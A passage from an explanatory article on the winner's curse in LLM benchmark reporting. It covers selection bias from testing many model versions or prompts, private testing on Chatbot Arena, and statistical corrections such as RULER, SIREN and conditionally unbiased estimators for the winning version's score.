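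The bias is smaller when the versions truly differ. With two equally good versions, the higher score is on average 1.2 points too high. If one version is truly 5 points better than the other, it nearly always scores higher, and the bias is only about 0.3 points.

### Why shared items shrink the bias

Developers normally run all versions on the same items. An easy set of items then raises every score together, which doesn't help any version to win. If the scores of any two versions have correlation $\rho$, only the uncorrelated part of the noise affects who wins, and the bias for ten equally good versions is

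$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\times 3.15\text{ points}.$$

If every version has the same chance of passing a given item and these chances follow the Beta distribution that Wang found, the correlation is 0.5 and the bias is 2.2 points. At a correlation of 0.9, the bias would be 1.0 point.

The correlation is easy to get wrong. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured it for five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model, ranked by the plain average of their scores on two benchmarks. Pooling all the items gave a correlation of about 0.90, but the correlation of the ranked score was only 0.46. These differ because the pool consists mostly of MMLU's 14,042 questions, on which the versions nearly always agreed, while the noise in the ranked score comes mostly from GSM8K's 1,319 questions, on which they agreed much less. In the example above, a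 correlation of 0.46 would mean a bias of 2.3 points instead of 1.0. The correlation also depends on what counts as a repetition, since drawing new MMLU subjects instead of new questions raised the correlation of the ranked score to 0.92.

Yang and Chen use this correlation to calculate how many hidden versions a developer could have tested before a published lead over a rival model would no longer be significant. If the developer tested only one version, a lead of 1.64 standard errors is significant at the 5% level. If it tested 27, the lead must be 2.90 standard errors under a correction that is valid for any correlation. Correlation lowers the required lead, and in their scenarios 27 related versions required the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 of 394 leads over the next model down were not significant even if only one version had been tested, so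 hidden versions matter only for the other three.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The figure of 27 is the number of versions Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, according to Yang and Chen. Arena users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores on the Elo scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one that the higher-scoring model wins. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Arena let some developers, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

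Arena, the organization that runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary variance. It estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Against evenly matched opponents with known scores, 3,000 votes per version give a standard error of about $\frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{3000}}=6.3$ points, so the best score among 50 identical versions would be about 14 points too high on average. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would require scores with a standard deviation of 65 points, about ten times what chance would produce with that many votes.

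Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is right as far as bias is concerned, because a score that is 50 points higher is not biased if the version is truly 50 points better.

Arena's reply is less convincing on the experiments in *The Leaderboard Illusion* in which identical or nearly identical versions of a model got different scores. Arena answered that scores such as 1069 and 1054 have overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference is within the expected noise. But a developer who can publish the 1069 and discard the 1054 benefits from that noise. Arena also said that it publishes only the score of the model that the developer releases. Simon Willison objected on his blog that developers can still choose the version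 with the highest score and quietly withdraw the rest.

Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. A score from the new votes alone would have no selection bias, but if Arena pools them with the old ones, part of the bias remains. For example, an excess of 11 points from 3,000 old votes would still be about 7 points after pooling them with 2,000 new ones.

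### Correcting the top of a public leaderboard

The winner's curse doesn't require one developer to test many versions. A leaderboard also picks the highest of many noisy scores, so its top score is biased even if every developer submitted a single model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this bias with a method called RULER:

1. Draw $m$ tasks with replacement from the benchmark's $N$ tasks, with $m$ smaller than $N$. They use $m=N^{0.9}$ rounded down, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.
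2. Rank all the models on this resample and find the winner $w$.
3. Subtract the winner's score on all $N$ tasks from its score on the resample.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, average the differences and multiply by $\sqrt{m/N}$, because a score on $N$ tasks is less noisy than one on $m$.

The method subtracts the result from the top score. It uses small resamples because some of the gaps between the observed scores are due to chance. With $m=N$, the noise in a resample would be about as large as those gaps, so the method would treat chance leads as real. A smaller $m$ makes the noise larger than the gaps.

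Xu and colleagues applied RULER to 14 benchmarks, which lowered the top scores by 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest correction was for a set of only 50 instruction-following tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which had results for 173 systems, the score of the two tied leaders fell from 79.2% to 78.3%. If 173 equally good systems had each run separate tasks, the top score would have been about 4.9 points too high, but these systems shared their tasks and few were close to the top. The 0.9-point correction is still larger than seven of the 13 increases in the leaderboard's record in 2025.

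To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored the winner on the other half. The correction reduced the size of the mean error, averaged over the 14 benchmarks, from 2.38 points to 0.73. The uncorrected error would be smaller on a full leaderboard, because halving the number of tasks makes the bias about 1.4 times as large. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the bias from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the root mean squared error fell only from 1.97 to 1.55. Most of the remaining error is sampling noise, which no correction for selection can remove.

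RULER treats the tasks as random draws from a population, so it corrects the top score as an estimate of generalized accuracy. If the models' answers never varied, a score on all 500 tasks would already equal bank accuracy exactly. The method needs every candidate's result on every task, so it can correct for choosing the best of 173 published systems but not for versions that developers tested privately and never submitted.

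### Choosing the best prompt

Many developers keep the model fixed and search for a prompt that makes it score higher. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) studied this practice with 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. An automatic search produced a shortlist of prompts for each model. The paper's method, SIREN, then uses a separate set of questions for the final evaluation. It splits the full set in half ten times, each time using one half to set a weight for every prompt on the shortlist and the other half to score the weighted mixture. SIREN reports the average of the ten scores.

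Reporting the highest score on the shortlist gave figures that averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. SIREN's average error was between −0.20 and +0.08 points. Most of this difference probably comes from the choice of reference value rather than the winner's curse. The reference value is the performance of SIREN's own mixture, which hardly favours the better prompts. For example, two prompts that score 35% and 30% get weights of 51% and 49%. SIREN therefore reports something close to the average score on the shortlist, while a developer would deploy the best prompt.

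Another method in the same experiments gives a better idea of the bias. It also splits the questions repeatedly, but it picks the single best prompt on one half and scores it on the other. The highest score on the shortlist was 0.7 to 0.9 points above this method's average result. Even this gap may slightly overstate the winner's curse, because choosing with only half the questions is less reliable and tends to pick a somewhat worse prompt. Zhang and colleagues warn that distances from their reference value combine estimation error with differences between the reporting rules.

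### Fresh items for the winner

The simplest fix is to choose the winner and then test it on new items. If the developer reports only the new score, it is unbiased no matter how she chose the winner, as long as she chose before seeing that score. The drawback is that she discards the winner's results from the first test.

Pooling the two tests brings back part of the bias. But Cohen and Sackrowitz (1989), in *Two stage conditionally unbiased estimators of the selected mean*, showed that Rao-Blackwellisation can still use some of the information from the first test. For normal, gamma and binomial data, they looked for conditionally unbiased estimators, meaning ones whose average is correct across all the repetitions in which the same version wins. Li, Stallard and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased estimation in two-stage adaptive enrichment designs*, extended the idea to a broad class of selection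 rules for clinical trials that continue only with the most promising patient groups.

For two versions tested on separate items, let $x_W$ and $x_L$ be the winner's and loser's scores on $n_1$ items each, and let $y$ be the winner's score on $n_2$ fresh items. The winner's pooled score is $\bar x=(n_1x_W+n_2y)/(n_1+n_2)$. Scores on hundreds of items are close to normal, with a variance of $\sigma^2$ per item. The derivation then has three steps:

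- The fresh score $y$ is unbiased given who won, so it can serve as the starting estimate.
- Given who won, $\bar x$ and $x_L$ together are a complete sufficient statistic. The minimum-variance conditionally unbiased estimator is therefore the average of $y$ given these two numbers.
- If $\bar x$ is known, $x_W$ is normally distributed around it, except that it can't be below $x_L$, because the winner would then have lost. Removing those values raises the average of $x_W$ above $\bar x$. Since the pooled score is fixed, the average of $y$ must be below it.

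Write $v=\sigma/\sqrt{n_1+n_2}$ for the standard error of the pooled score and $r=n_1/n_2$. With $\phi$ and $\Phi$ as the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_W=\bar x-v\sqrt r\,\frac{\phi(h)}{\Phi(h)},\qquad h=\frac{\sqrt r\,(\bar x-x_L)}{v}.$$

Suppose version A wins the first test with 73% on 500 items and then scores 70% on 500 fresh ones, so its pooled score is 71.5%. With $\sigma^2=0.21$, the estimate depends on how close the loser came:

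| Loser's score in the first test | Estimate for version A |
|---|---|
| 65.0% | 71.5% |
| 71.0% | 70.6% |
| 72.8% | 69.4% |

After a clear win, the formula uses all the data as if there had been no selection. After a narrow win, it discounts the first test heavily, and the estimate can be lower than the fresh score. With more than two versions, $x_L$ is the best of the losing scores. For pass-or-fail items, the developer can also count orders exactly, as with an early stop, but leave out those in which A would have lost the first test. This again gives 70.6% for the middle row.

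If the two versions are in fact equally good, these are the errors of the three ways to score the winner, in percentage points:

| Estimate | Bias | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh 500 items only | 0 | 2.05 |
| Conditionally unbiased | 0 | 1.68 |
| Pooled over all 1,000 items | 0.58 | 1.45 |

The conditionally unbiased estimate is clearly better than the fresh score alone, but the pooled score is closer to the truth on average despite its bias. When there are many versions, however, the pooled score can be less accurate than the fresh score alone. For example, with 27 equally good versions, it has a bias of about 2 points and a root mean squared error of 2.35. Li and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulated trials. The pooled estimate usually had the lower mean squared error, but had the higher one when the treatment did not work and a trial had continued only because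 of a lucky first stage.

The formula is valid only for the selection rule it assumes. It would need a different cut-off if the developer also considered speed or cost when choosing, and it would have to allow for the correlation between scores if the versions were tested on the same items. *Unbiased Estimation Following Selection for Bernoulli Populations* (Sanchez, 1989) gives a general method for pass-or-fail experiments whose stopping point depends on the results, such as a search that keeps testing whichever version looks best. The fresh score needs none of these adjustments.

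### Can stored scores replace the fresh ones?

A developer who can't afford new test items may want to correct the best version's score using the results she already has. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows how far this is possible. It studies a program that generates several answers, has a judge model score each one repeatedly, and keeps the answer with the highest average. The same mathematics applies to choosing among versions of a model, where each score comes from a separate batch of test items.

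Suppose a developer has three batches of items. She picks the version that scores best on two batches combined, scores it on the third, and repeats this until each batch has been held out once. The average of the three held-out scores is unbiased because each score comes from a batch that wasn't used to choose the version in that round. But it estimates the expected success rate of a version chosen using two batches, not the success rate of the particular version that scores best on all three combined, and different rounds may pick different versions.

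Shah and Li prove that this limit is unavoidable. With $K$ independent scores per candidate, an unbiased estimate of the value of choosing with $J$ scores exists if and only if $J<K$. The proof uses the same polynomial-degree argument that rules out an unbiased estimate of pass@k from fewer than $k$ attempts. If all $K$ scores are used to make the choice, no formula applied to those scores gives an unbiased estimate of the result for every distribution of scores. One fresh score for the winner makes an unbiased estimate possible, but if that score comes from a single test item, the estimate will be either 0% or 100%.

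Choosing a version with all but one of the batches comes closest to using all the data, but it makes the estimate noisy. Suppose version A scores 80% and 60% on two batches, and version B scores 60% and 80%. If the developer leaves out the first batch, she chooses B for its score on the second, and B gets 60% on the first. If she leaves out the second, she chooses A, which also gets 60% on the batch left out. The estimate is therefore 60%, although both versions average 70%. In a near tie, leaving out a batch on which one version did well makes the developer choose the other, which did badly on that batch. Such ties become rarer as the number of batches grows, but the estimate is far too low when they happen.

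For normally distributed scores with variance $\sigma^2$, Shah and Li show that the worst-case mean squared error of any unbiased estimator with $J=K-1$ is of order $\sigma^2/\sqrt K$, while a biased estimator can achieve order $\sigma^2/K$. Halving the worst-case root mean squared error therefore takes about 16 times as many scores with an unbiased estimator and four times as many with a biased one. With two equally good candidates and 100 scores each, the mean squared error is $0.0325\sigma^2$ for their rotation method and $0.0319\sigma^2$ for the best unbiased estimator. The higher of the two averages is biased upward by the winner's curse, but its mean squared error is lower, at $0.0100\sigma^2$.

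The developer can avoid most of this added error by using fewer scores to choose a version. If she chooses with 50 of the 100 and keeps the rest for evaluation, the smallest possible error of an unbiased estimator in the same example is $0.0085\sigma^2$, which is lower than the biased estimate's error. However, she is then estimating the success rate of the version chosen with half the data, which can differ from that of the version chosen with all of it.

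Shah and Li used simulated scores in all their experiments, and they stress that the guarantee depends on the scores being independent. If a judge's error about an answer partly persists from one score to the next, the held-out score includes some of the same error that helped the answer get selected. In a simulation where scores had a standard deviation of 0.4, a correlation of 0.1 between repeated scores of the same answer made the estimate 0.04 too high, and a correlation of 0.8 made it 0.24 too high. Test batches built from the same question templates could cause the same problem.

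Every correction described here, except scoring the winning version on new items, requires the results of the losing versions. Developers rarely publish those results, and readers can't tell from a report that losing versions were left out, the way they can with omitted items. An outside evaluator who draws new items after the release doesn't need the losing results or the number of versions tested.
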